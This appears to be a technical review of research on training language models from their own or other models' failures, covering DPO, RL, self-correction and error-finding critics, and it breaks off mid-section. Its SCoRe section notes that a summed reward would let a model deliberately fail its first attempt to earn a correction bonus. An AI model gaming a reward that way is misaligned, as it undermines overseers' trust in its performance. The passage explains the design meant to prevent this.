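*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compares a stronger model's correct solutions, a model's own correct solutions and its own wrong ones as training data. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems similar to those in GSM8K and MATH and solved them. Models with 7 billion parameters improved slowly when fine-tuned on these solutions. Doubling the number of problems removed about 10 percent of the remaining errors on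 GSM8K and about 3 percent on MATH.

Setlur and colleagues then had a fine-tuned model solve the same problems. Training on up to four of its correct solutions per problem worked as well as training on the stronger models' solutions to twice as many problems. With only one solution per problem, training on the model's own solutions still beat training on a stronger model's by more than one point. The researchers attribute this to the model's own solutions already being more probable, which makes them easier to learn without memorising. A model can therefore benefit from training on its own output even when that output contains no failures.

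However, a solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the correct answer. In one problem about a girl saving for a 100-dollar wallet, the model calculated that she needed 200 dollars, but ignored that figure and got the right answer. As Setlur and colleagues trained on more of the model's correct solutions to a fixed set of problems, accuracy levelled off, and on GSM8K it eventually fell.

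### Locating the wrong step

Ordinary DPO with the model's own wrong solutions as rejected answers did not improve on SFT. DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected solution, including any correct steps. Setlur and colleagues got much better results by first finding the step that caused the solution to fail.

Suppose the jacket question asks what two jackets would cost at the original price, plus 10 dollars for delivery. The right answer is 210 dollars, but the model takes four steps and gets 202. To find the error, a developer has the model finish the solution ten times from each point and counts the correct final answers.

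| Solution so far | Correct endings out of 10 | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3 | – |
| Step 1: The sale price is 80 percent of the original price | 6 | +0.3 |
| Step 2: 20 percent of 80 is 16, so the original price was 96 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Step 3: Two jackets cost 192 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 4: With delivery, the total is 202 | 0 | 0 |

The success rate after step $i$ estimates the step's value $Q_i$, the probability of reaching the right answer from there. The change is the step's advantage:

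$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$$

Step 1 helps, but step 2 makes the solution wrong. Steps 3 and 4 apply correct arithmetic to a wrong number, so their advantage is zero.

Setlur and colleagues cut each wrong solution after the first step with the lowest value and used the shortened solution as the rejected answer in DPO. A step's value was the estimated chance that at least one of five continuations from it would succeed, so only steps from which the model rarely recovered got a low value. This training performed as well as SFT on eight times as many synthetic problems. The eightfold gain is in data, not computation, since the method samples eight wrong solutions per problem and then several continuations from every step.

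Both kinds of DPO used the model's own failures, so the gain over ordinary DPO came from how the method used them. Setlur and colleagues did not test failures from another model, but a developer could locate errors in a teacher's wrong solution the same way, by having the model continue from each step.

Their theory also describes a cleaner method than the one that produced the eightfold gain. They proved that DPO is equivalent to reinforcement learning weighted by each step's advantage if the chosen and rejected answers are identical until the step in question and differ from there. In the main experiments, the chosen answer was a separate, complete solution, so training also made the good steps before the error less likely.

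A few continuations may not be enough to find the right step. If one of the ten endings after step 2 had been correct, step 3 would have had the lowest value, and the cut would have come too late. In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026), 16 continuations from each point resolved only 2.3 to 24.0 percent of the differences between neighbouring steps. With that many continuations, two success rates near 50 percent must differ by about 35 points to be distinguishable from chance variation. In the same paper, rejecting every low-value step, including steps that only inherited an earlier mistake, reduced accuracy by 7.5 points.

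Whether training on failures helps also depends on the starting model. On a simple path-finding task, Setlur and colleagues found that it helped after a short period of SFT but not after the model had memorised its training examples. By then the model's continuations usually succeeded, so they no longer showed which step was weak.

### Training only on wrong answers

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning that used only its wrong attempts. The model attempted each of 7,500 MATH problems eight times per round. A second run used only the correct attempts.

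The table shows the percentage of problems that each model solved at least once in 1 or 256 attempts. AIME 2025 is a set of competition problems.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
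| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct attempts at one tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on wrong attempts alone raised first-attempt accuracy on MATH almost as much as PPO and GRPO did. It also preserved the range of problems the model could solve given many attempts, whereas training on correct attempts reduced it. The 256-attempt results on AIME are less certain, because the set has only 30 problems and the gain over the starting model is two problems.

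Zhu and colleagues explain the result by how training redistributes probability. Lowering a wrong token's score raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to how likely they already are, as in the earlier four-answer example. Lowering the wrong answer of 96 dollars therefore also raises the correct answer of 100 dollars. Training on correct attempts instead takes probability from every answer the model did not sample, including other correct ones.

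With fresh samples, the penalty on a mistake also shrinks as the mistake becomes rarer. It would not shrink in this way with a fixed set of another model's wrong solutions, which Zhu and colleagues did not test.

Training on wrong answers alone can work only if the model's other likely answers are good. Qwen3-4B could already solve 94.5 percent of MATH problems when it wrote out long reasoning. With long reasoning switched off, training on wrong attempts raised its score to 94.0 percent, while training on correct attempts did not improve it. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that training on wrong answers alone worked in domains where the model was already strong. On logic tasks where the model was weak, training on correct answers alone did consistently better.

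GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) uses these failures by adjusting each wrong answer's reward according to the model's confidence. With 16 attempts per problem, this brought substantial additional gains on the harder MATH problems.

The best penalty for failures may depend on whether the samples are fresh. Zhu and colleagues got their best overall results by giving correct attempts a tenth of the weight of wrong ones. *RIFT* (2026), which trains on a fixed set of the model's answers, gives correct answers more weight, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and −0.2 for wrong ones. The weaker penalty makes sense because *RIFT*, unlike TOPR, doesn't reduce the influence of old mistakes over time.

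### Failed agent runs marked in the prompt

A model can also learn from a failure by imitating it, with the prompt marking it as a failure. *Learning From Failure* (Wang, 2024), a preprint, introduced this method for agents, and *NAT* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) reported the full results. GPT-3.5 attempted GSM8K problems with a calculator, and the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on the recorded runs. They added a request for a correct solution to the prompt of each successful run and a request for an incorrect solution to the prompt of each failed run. After training, they always asked the model for a correct solution.

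Training on a failed run marked this way makes it more likely when the prompt asks for an incorrect solution, but doesn't directly make it less likely when the prompt asks for a correct one. Because the model uses the same parameters for both requests, useful reasoning and mistakes from failed runs can both carry over when it is asked for a correct solution.

Trained only on successful runs, the model solved 35.6 percent of the GSM8K test problems. Adding failed runs without marking them raised this to 44.4 percent, and marking them raised it to 46.9 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from having more of GPT-3.5's reasoning to imitate. Incorrect tool calls also rose, from 3.6 percent with successful runs alone to 10.5 percent with unmarked failures and 7.9 percent with marked ones.

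Wang and colleagues also varied the source of the failures. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of word problems after training with 10,000 marked failures from either GPT-3.5 or a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B close to the model being trained.

| Successful runs | No failures | Llama's failures | GPT-3.5's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 55.9% | 52.7% | 64.6% |
| 5,000 | 64.2% | 58.0% | 67.4% |

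The external failures helped, while the failures closer to the model's own made it worse. This is consistent with the distribution-shift explanation, which concerns training a model to make failures less likely. A model trained to imitate failures benefits when a better model wrote them. The problems probably also differed in difficulty, since GPT-3.5 would fail mostly on hard ones and Llama on many easier ones.

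*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reports that imitating wrong reasoning improves performance outside the training domain. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) later tested the method on three models that had already been through reinforcement learning and did not reliably find this gain. Scores on ARC, a set of science questions, rose for two of the models, but the average over seven benchmarks fell for all three.

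### Pushing down failed agent runs

DPO on an agent's own failed runs can improve the agent without further interaction with the web. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent that searches the web to answer difficult questions. After SFT, the agent attempted each task several times, and a judge model scored the attempts. DPO on pairs drawn from the two best and two worst attempts raised the agent's scores on all six benchmarks by 1.0 to 3.9 points.

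*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) used failures generated from rules. All the variants trained against negative examples scored lower than a control that continued SFT for the same number of steps. On the hard test tasks, the variants scored between 36.6 and 78.6 percent, and the control scored 82.6 percent. An unlikelihood penalty on adding items to a shopping cart one at a time reduced success at adding several items from 96 to 30 percent.

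The models learned not to close their tool calls, which became clear only when they carried out new tasks. During training, the loss on the negative examples had fallen to zero, which looked like success. A faulty call generated by a rule can share most of its tokens with a correct one, so training may have penalized tokens that correct calls need. These results and OffSeeker's involve different tasks and training data, so they don't show that the source of the failures caused the difference.

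Locating the error could reduce such damage, and in some failed runs one step stands out. *TRACE* (2026) estimates how much each turn of an agent's run helped or hurt. In one six-turn example, the agent had already found enough to answer correctly but discarded the answer in the fifth turn. That turn scored −4.83, and no other turn scored below −0.78.

### Own and external failures compared

The closest recent comparison in preference training comes from Di and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to train a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. They then ran DPO on three models, with each model's own correct solutions as the chosen answers. The rejected answers were either these convincing errors or ordinary wrong solutions, probably sampled from the model being trained. The table gives the average over seven benchmarks.

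| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 39.43 | 32.14 | 24.53 |
| Then DPO, ordinary errors | 38.86 | 28.28 | 24.01 |
| Then DPO, convincing errors | 39.89 | 32.69 | 24.77 |
| Then imitation of wrong solutions | 37.86 | 31.89 | 23.42 |

Training with the convincing errors worked better than training with ordinary ones for all three models, but it improved on reinforcement learning alone by at most 0.55 points. The abstract claims an average improvement of 2.03 percent over models trained with reinforcement learning, but in the table, 2.03 points is the gap between training with the convincing errors and imitating wrong solutions for Qwen2.5-7B.

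Plausibility may explain why the error-writing model's mistakes were more useful than ordinary errors. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) also found that models learned more from near misses than from other wrong answers. But the two kinds of errors may also have come from different problems. Sampling can produce ordinary errors only on problems the trained model sometimes gets wrong, while the error-writing model can also supply mistakes on problems the trained model always solves.

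Di and colleagues also showed that DPO depends on reliable labels. When they stopped requiring the error-writing model's answers to be wrong, DPO lowered the average on five mathematics benchmarks from the untrained model's 33.28 to 26.99. With the requirement, DPO raised the average to 34.53. The unchecked Qwen answers in *3D-Properties* may have done similar harm.

*ReflectRL* (Bi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared sources of failures by putting a failed solution in the prompt and asking the model to repair it. Failures from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, raised accuracy on hard mathematics problems far more than the model's own failures did. Failures from a weaker model lowered accuracy. Both the correct beginning of R1's solution and the error contributed to the gain, so R1's failures partly served as hints.

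Training with R1's failures in some of the prompts, and gradually removing them, gave an average of 42.4 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0 for GRPO. The model practised repairing these failures, but training never directly lowered the probability of R1's solutions.

None of these comparisons fully controls for difficulty. Bi and colleagues come closest, because they subtract the model's accuracy on the same problem without a failed solution in the prompt. But R1 may have completed most of a problem before making a mistake, leaving the model less to do.

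How developers collect a teacher's failures can make the imbalance worse. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025), which trains a student model on a teacher's right and wrong solutions, builds pairs only from problems the teacher failed at least once before solving. Pairs built from the student's own attempts would come from problems the student sometimes fails, which may be much easier. A fair comparison of the two sources would use only problems on which both models produce right and wrong solutions.

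## Learning to correct first attempts

A model can also learn from a failure by reading it and producing something better. On the jacket question, it might see its own answer of 96 dollars with an instruction to check it, and learn to reply with 100 dollars. This training doesn't have to lower the probability of the wrong answer, so squeezing and displacement matter less here. The source of the failure still matters because the model will have to correct its own mistakes in use, and practice on mistakes from elsewhere may not prepare it for them.

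### Stored correction traces

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash two attempts at each MATH problem. Before the second attempt, they told the model that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any, without saying whether there was one. Without training in self-correction, the model did worse on the second attempt because it changed many more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

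Two supervised baselines used stored correction traces. For STaR, the model wrote pairs of attempts and the researchers fine-tuned it on those that went from wrong to right, repeating this for three rounds. For Pair-SFT, they built the traces by pairing the model's wrong answers with correct answers to the same problems, and trained once. A variant of each method added pairs in which both answers were right, to teach the model to leave right answers unchanged.

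The table gives percentages of the 500 test problems. The last row shows results for SCoRe, the reinforcement learning method that Kumar and colleagues developed in response.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR with right-to-right pairs | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
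| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Kumar and colleagues then tested whether Pair-SFT had taught the model to correct its current mistakes. They compared its corrections of stored first attempts, which it had written before training, with its corrections of fresh ones. As training went on, the model got better at correcting the stored attempts, even on held-out problems, but worse at correcting fresh ones. They attribute this to distribution shift. Since the same model wrote both sets of attempts, even fairly small changes in a model after it writes them seem to matter. The decline is unlikely to have come from the remaining mistakes being harder, since first-attempt accuracy had hardly changed.

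The fine-tuned baselines also learned to change almost nothing, often repeating their first attempt word for word. Kumar and colleagues call this behavior collapse. In the extreme case, Pair-SFT with right-to-right pairs did not turn any wrong test answer right or any right one wrong.

Training a model on fresh samples of its own attempts does not by itself teach it to correct them. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to reward correct second attempts, the second attempts improved no more than the first. A model can earn the same reward on the training problems by getting the first attempt right and repeating it, which is easier to learn than correction.

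### SCoRe's two stages

SCoRe first trains the second attempt while holding the first one still. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be 1 if the first or second attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong. Leaving out a small general penalty, the first stage maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r_2 - \beta_2\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The penalty applies only to the first attempt and keeps it close to what the untrained model would write, so the model can't succeed by improving its first attempt and copying it.

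The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second, $\alpha(r_2 - r_1)$, with $\alpha = 10$.

| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward for the first | Reward for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 11 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 |

If the model received the sum of the two rewards, it could raise its total reward from 2 to 11 by deliberately failing the first attempt and then correcting it. SCoRe avoids this incentive because the update for each attempt uses only that attempt's reward.

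### What improved

Kumar and colleagues report a 15.6-point gain in self-correction on MATH. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points between the first and second attempts before SCoRe training, and rose by 4.4 points after it. Of the 15.6-point difference, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers.

SCoRe's second attempts were correct 10.2 percentage points more often than Pair-SFT's, but its first attempts were already 7.6 points ahead. SCoRe corrected 29 wrong answers and Pair-SFT corrected 27, although SCoRe had fewer wrong answers to correct. SCoRe also changed 7 correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 18 for Pair-SFT.

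Programming gives stronger evidence of repair. Kumar and colleagues used SCoRe to train Gemini 1.0 Pro on the short programming tasks in MBPP, then tested it on a separate set, HumanEval. The trained model's accuracy rose from 52.4 percent on the first attempt to 64.6 percent on the second, a gain of 12.2 points, compared with 3.0 for the untrained model. The share of problems corrected on the second attempt was 7.9 percent before training and 15.2 percent after.

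Pair-SFT did almost as well as SCoRe at repairing programs from another model, PaLM 2. It repaired 59.8 percent of them, compared with 60.6 percent for SCoRe and 47.3 percent for the untrained model. But when Pair-SFT revised its own programs on HumanEval, accuracy fell from 56.1 to 54.3 percent. Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence for sampling from the current model. However, the two tests also differ in that every PaLM 2 program was wrong, so a change could do no harm, whereas some of the model's own programs were right and it had to recognise them.

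Other comparisons leave it uncertain how much fresh samples contribute. Replacing reinforcement learning with STaR in the second stage lowered second-attempt accuracy on MATH from 64.4 to 58.4 percent, but STaR imitates only successful corrections, so the swap also removed the negative gradient from failed ones. In some SCoRe runs, Kumar and colleagues also had the model write new corrections to stored first attempts from the untrained model, and found this especially helpful when training data was scarce. Old failures can therefore be useful as inputs if the model generates new corrections during training.

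Later methods build on the same idea. *ScRPO* (2025) prompts the model with its own wrong solutions and rewards corrections that reach the right answer. *Learning from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) puts the mistake, an analysis and the correction into one continuous answer, so the model doesn't need a separate second attempt.

### Planted errors

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested whether training on artificial mistakes could replace reinforcement learning. They trained three small models on four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku. In a fifth of the worked solutions, they inserted one to four wrong steps, each followed by a statement that it was wrong and then the correct step. They trained the models to write the statement and the correction, but not the wrong step.

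The planted errors closely resembled natural ones. Wu and colleagues took 100 multiplication errors made by a copy of the model trained without planted errors, and for each one generated 10,000 versions of the same step with planted errors. These versions included the exact natural error in 95 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the model.

Even so, the models often missed natural errors. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94 percent of planted errors but only 8 percent of natural ones. On multiplication, gemma-3 recognised 83 percent of planted errors but only 20 percent of natural ones. Qwen2.5 recognised 78 percent of natural multiplication errors but corrected only 40 percent, compared with 99 percent of planted ones. It sometimes flagged a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

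Covering the right errors was therefore not enough. The model can often catch a planted error by redoing the step, because planted errors fall at random places, mostly on steps it can do. Natural errors fall where the model tends to go wrong, so redoing the step may give the same result. This can't be the whole explanation, because recognition also collapsed on Sudoku, where checking a move is much easier than finding one. Wu and colleagues didn't train on natural errors, so we don't know whether those would have worked better under the same supervised method.

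### Other models' mistakes, corrected by GPT-4

Mistakes from elsewhere look more useful when the goal is a better first attempt. In *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, An, Ma and colleagues (2023) collected wrong solutions from several models, including LLaMA-2, WizardMath, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 then identified the wrong step, explained the mistake and tried to complete the solution correctly. The researchers kept only corrections that reached the right answer, about 12,500 of them for GSM8K. They mixed these with ordinary worked solutions and fine-tuned models to write the correction given the wrong solution, which they excluded from the loss.

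Training on the corrections improved first-attempt accuracy for all five models on all five tests, by 0.3 to 4.6 points. LLaMA-2-70B rose from 81.4 to 83.5 percent on GSM8K and from 23.6 to 25.0 percent on MATH. Extra data explains only part of this gain. With the same number of training tokens, ordinary solutions alone gave 82.1 percent on GSM8K, 1.4 points below the mixture of solutions and corrections. Removing GPT-4's explanations of the mistakes also lowered accuracy considerably, so the models seem to have learned from them.

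An and colleagues never asked the trained models to correct anything at test time, so these gains don't conflict with the failure of stored traces in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. An and colleagues also didn't compare a model's own mistakes with other models' mistakes.

A model's own failures can be hard to use for training because the model may be unable to correct them. When An and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate corrections, it corrected 37.5 percent of LLaMA-2-70B's wrong MATH solutions but only 8.0 percent of its own. They suggest that GPT-4's mistakes came from harder problems. A data set that keeps only successful corrections will therefore contain few of the strongest model's own mistakes, and those will tend to be the easier ones.

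### The same error in two places

The way a prompt presents an error also affects whether a model corrects it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and let the model continue. In the simplest case, the text gives 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. The blind spot is the proportion of successful corrections that disappears when the error is in the model's reply:

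$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

On GSM8K problems with planted errors, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached the right answer 65.2 percent of the time when the error was in the user's message and 1.9 percent of the time when it was in the model's own reply. This relative drop of 97.1 percent is the model's blind spot. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 models without reasoning training. These models often failed to correct errors that they had the knowledge to correct. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent.

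Tsui inserted most of the errors in the model's replies, which makes them external failures, so the test varies who appears to have made the mistake rather than who made it. The two conditions also differ in where the error falls, since an error in the user's message comes before a new reply, while an error in the model's reply comes in the middle of one, where the model may simply stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these effects.

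Changing the presentation helped much less with mistakes that models had really made and left uncorrected. When Tsui moved these mistakes into the user's message, models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) similarly reports that four models without reasoning training solved fewer than 40 percent of problems even when the location of the error was known.

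Tsui traces the blind spot to training data that contains almost no corrections. In several popular SFT collections, the median answer had none of the words, such as "wait" or "however", that often signal a correction. In OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning models' answers, the median answer had 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 answers from a similar collection cut its blind spot by 76 percent. On the GSM8K problems, its success rate rose from 1.9 to 36.3 percent when the error was in its own reply, but fell from 65.2 to 55.6 percent when the error was in the user's message.

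More than 98 percent of those answers were not about mathematics, and other models had written them. External examples can therefore teach a model the habit of reviewing its work. They are less likely to give it the knowledge to fix mistakes it can't recognise. For those mistakes, it makes more sense to have the model practise on its own failures, with a reliable check of the result.

### Reasoning models and their own answers

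Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B did slightly better on the GSM8K problems when the error was in its own reply (91.6 percent correct) than when it was not (88.9 percent). Qwen3-14B averaged 84.3 percent across the three sets of errors with reasoning switched on, and 11.7 percent with it switched off.

Models are much less successful at correcting answers they reach themselves. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave eight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b, five sets of mathematics problems and examined everything the models wrote after first reaching an answer. More than 90 percent of these reflections confirmed the previous answer, and for most models under 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection raised final accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. Many first answers were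 already right, which limits the possible gain, and the count leaves out errors that a model fixed before reaching an answer. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found only five repaired answers when DeepSeek-R1 checked its work, and all five were changes of format.

Kang and colleagues also tested whether more examples of correction would help. They fine-tuned two models on solutions by Qwen3-8B, varying the share that contained a successful correction from none to all. The chance that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would follow a wrong answer with a right one was 5.0 percent when no solutions contained a successful correction and 5.3 percent when all did. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it fell from 4.1 to 3.6 percent. The training data included other reflections in every run, so these results don't contradict Tsui's finding that such data can get a model to start checking its answers.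 They suggest that another model's successful corrections add little once a model already does so.

Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts didn't reliably teach correction either. Kang and colleagues compared two pairs of models before and after such training. First answers improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the contribution of reflection grew by 0.3 and 0.1. Unlike SCoRe, ordinary reinforcement learning gives no bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one.

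The model's mistakes can also mislead the teacher. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a solution and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token. If the student has wrongly chosen to calculate 20 percent of 80 and written 16, a teacher continuing from there may well add 16 to 80. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) describes this effect in a student trained only on problems it had failed. The student matched the teacher more closely during training, but its accuracy on new problems fell.

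*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tested whether training on verified corrections helps Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B recover from errors. A teacher with access to the solution wrote corrections starting from the point of error, and a checker removed those that failed. The students learned to predict such corrections on held-out questions, but after 48 updates they recovered from errors less often than students trained without the corrections. The test used only 25 held-out questions for the 4B model and 20 for the 8B model.

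## Learning to find errors in answers

A model can also learn to find errors in an answer without having to write a better one. Researchers use "critic" for a model that describes the errors and "verifier" for one that only scores answers or steps. The errors it trains on can come from the model whose answers it will later read, from another model, or from someone who planted them. When errors are planted, the developer knows where they are and can check whether the critic found them. But a critic that finds planted errors may still miss the ones that models make unprompted.

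A critic's own mistakes are distinct from the errors in the answers it reads. The earlier solution for two jackets went wrong in step 2 and arrived at 202 dollars instead of 210. A critic that approves all four steps has missed the error, which *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) calls a false acceptance. A critic that marks step 3 as the error has detected a problem but located it in the wrong step. A critic that marks a step in a correct solution as wrong has made a false rejection.

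### Planted and real bugs in programs

This problem arose early in programs that search code for bugs, because real bugs are scarce and planted ones are easy to make. In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) trained a model on Python functions, half of which contained a planted bug, such as a wrong variable. The model was almost perfect on other planted bugs, but its recall (the share of bugs it found) fell by 56 percent on real bugs from public code. When they added a realistic amount of correct code, only 3 percent of its warnings were right.

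They then tried training in two phases, first on about 150,000 planted bugs and then on a few hundred real ones. The second phase had far more correct functions than faulty ones. The table shows results on held-out real bugs. Precision is the share of warnings that were right.

| Training | Wrong variable, precision | Wrong variable, recall | Wrong operator, precision | Wrong operator, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
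| Planted bugs only | 3.4% | 35.4% | 9.7% | 49.1% |
| Real bugs only | 0% | 0% | 47.7% | 25.9% |
| Both mixed together | 5.7% | 24.1% | 13.0% | 41.6% |
| Planted, then more planted | 35.6% | 6.3% | 26.9% | 5.9% |
| Planted, then real | 64.8% | 13.7% | 52.3% | 44.0% |

The last two rows are an unusually clean comparison because only the source of the bugs changed in the second phase, while the balance of faulty and correct code stayed the same. Real bugs raised both precision and recall. The planted bugs were useful too. When the detector was trained on only 626 real examples of wrong variables and no planted ones, it never raised a warning.

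### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that is the best-known critic trained on planted errors. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had caught it in a code review. They were asked to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably harder to find. The same contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings, then used PPO to train the critic to score well on it.

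According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, the person who had inserted a bug could easily tell whether a critique caught it. Without a known bug, a contractor may miss the same problem the critic missed, or be unable to judge an obscure claim. Contractors agreed with one another more often when they had a description of the bug. Inserting bugs also keeps contractors from spending time on answers with no serious error. Because a model wrote the rest of the code, the examples are closer to what the critic will read than an existing collection of bugs would be.

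McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on held-out inserted bugs and on natural bugs that ChatGPT had made and a contractor had already noticed. On the inserted bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time. CriticGPT also caught many more of these bugs than ChatGPT did. By a rough extrapolation, a model without the special training would have needed 30 times as much pretraining compute to match it.

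Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8 percent of comparisons on natural bugs. A person had already found every bug in this set, which makes the human critics look better, and the bugs were also less severe on average. The drop from 80 percent therefore doesn't show that the training transferred badly. The comparison with ChatGPT better measures what the training added, and CriticGPT won 62.7 percent of those comparisons on natural bugs.

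### What the inserted bugs left out

Some of what CriticGPT learned was specific to inserted bugs. Before McAleese and colleagues added a search over possible critiques, the critic learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. At that stage, it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on natural bugs, though its claims were more often right. The researchers attributed the lower comprehensiveness partly to CriticGPT's caution and partly to ChatGPT's larger amount of training compute. CriticGPT was both more comprehensive and more often right than a version of ChatGPT trained with similar compute.

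The search generates 28 critiques or partial critiques and picks the one with the highest reward-model score plus a bonus for each problem it raises. A larger bonus gives longer critiques, which contain more real bugs but also more invented ones. CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial objections less often than ChatGPT, but much more often than people. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT's suggestions fell between CriticGPT and people working alone, because they often deleted bad suggestions.

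Critics trained only on ChatGPT's unaltered code, with whatever natural bugs it contained, did much worse at finding both inserted and natural bugs. Training on inserted bugs therefore prepared critics better even for natural ones, which is a strong case for external failures. The likely reason is the quality of the ratings, as McAleese and colleagues suspect that disagreement among contractors led to a worse reward model. But the unaltered code also contained fewer serious bugs to learn from, and GPT-4 rather than people judged this comparison.

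CriticGPT was also useful outside programming. It criticised answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless. In 24 percent of the cases where it reported a problem, a second review with the critique led to a substantially lower rating. Without a critique, a second contractor rated such answers that low only 6 percent of the time. The gap overstates the benefit of reading the critique, because the 24 percent covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

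An early critic of the same size did not significantly help contractors who had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs correctly solved a difficult contest problem. The critic generally could not find the bug in the wrong program. McAleese and colleagues had to sample ChatGPT many times to get any correct solution, so these natural errors were probably at or beyond the limit of what the critic could recognise.

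### From a model's own errors to planted ones

An earlier critic from OpenAI learned mostly from natural errors. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), labellers wrote critiques of mostly model-written summaries, and the critic learned to imitate these critiques. Other labellers then looked for flaws in summaries written by the critic's own model, summaries people had written honestly, and summaries people had written with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. They worked either alone or with eight suggestions from the critic.

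With the suggestions, labellers found about 50 percent more flaws overall, and more in each of the three kinds of summary. They found the deliberate flaw in 45 percent of the misleading summaries, compared with 27 percent without help. The extra criticisms were about as reliable as the others. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71 percent of criticisms valid when labellers had help, compared with 73 percent without it.

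Practice on a model's errors therefore carried over to flaws that people had planted to deceive. Saunders and colleagues did not train a second critic on planted flaws, so we don't know which kind of practice would have worked better. The figures also measure how well people did with the critic's help, and those people could ignore its bad suggestions.

They also asked whether a model can criticise its own summaries, which is hard if it lacks the knowledge to avoid the error. More capable models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but they also wrote helpful critiques of their own flawed summaries more often. The trend was less consistent on artificial tasks such as adding numbers and sorting words. Models could often tell that a summary was flawed without being able to name the flaw, and the gap between detecting and naming flaws did not clearly shrink as models became more capable.

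### Solutions that fool the verifier

A developer with plenty of natural errors still has to decide which are worth labelling. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) chose those that their current verifier missed. The verifier estimates the probability that each step of a mathematical solution is correct, then multiplies these estimates to score the whole solution. To train it, people marked the steps of solutions from a model based on GPT-4 as training labels.

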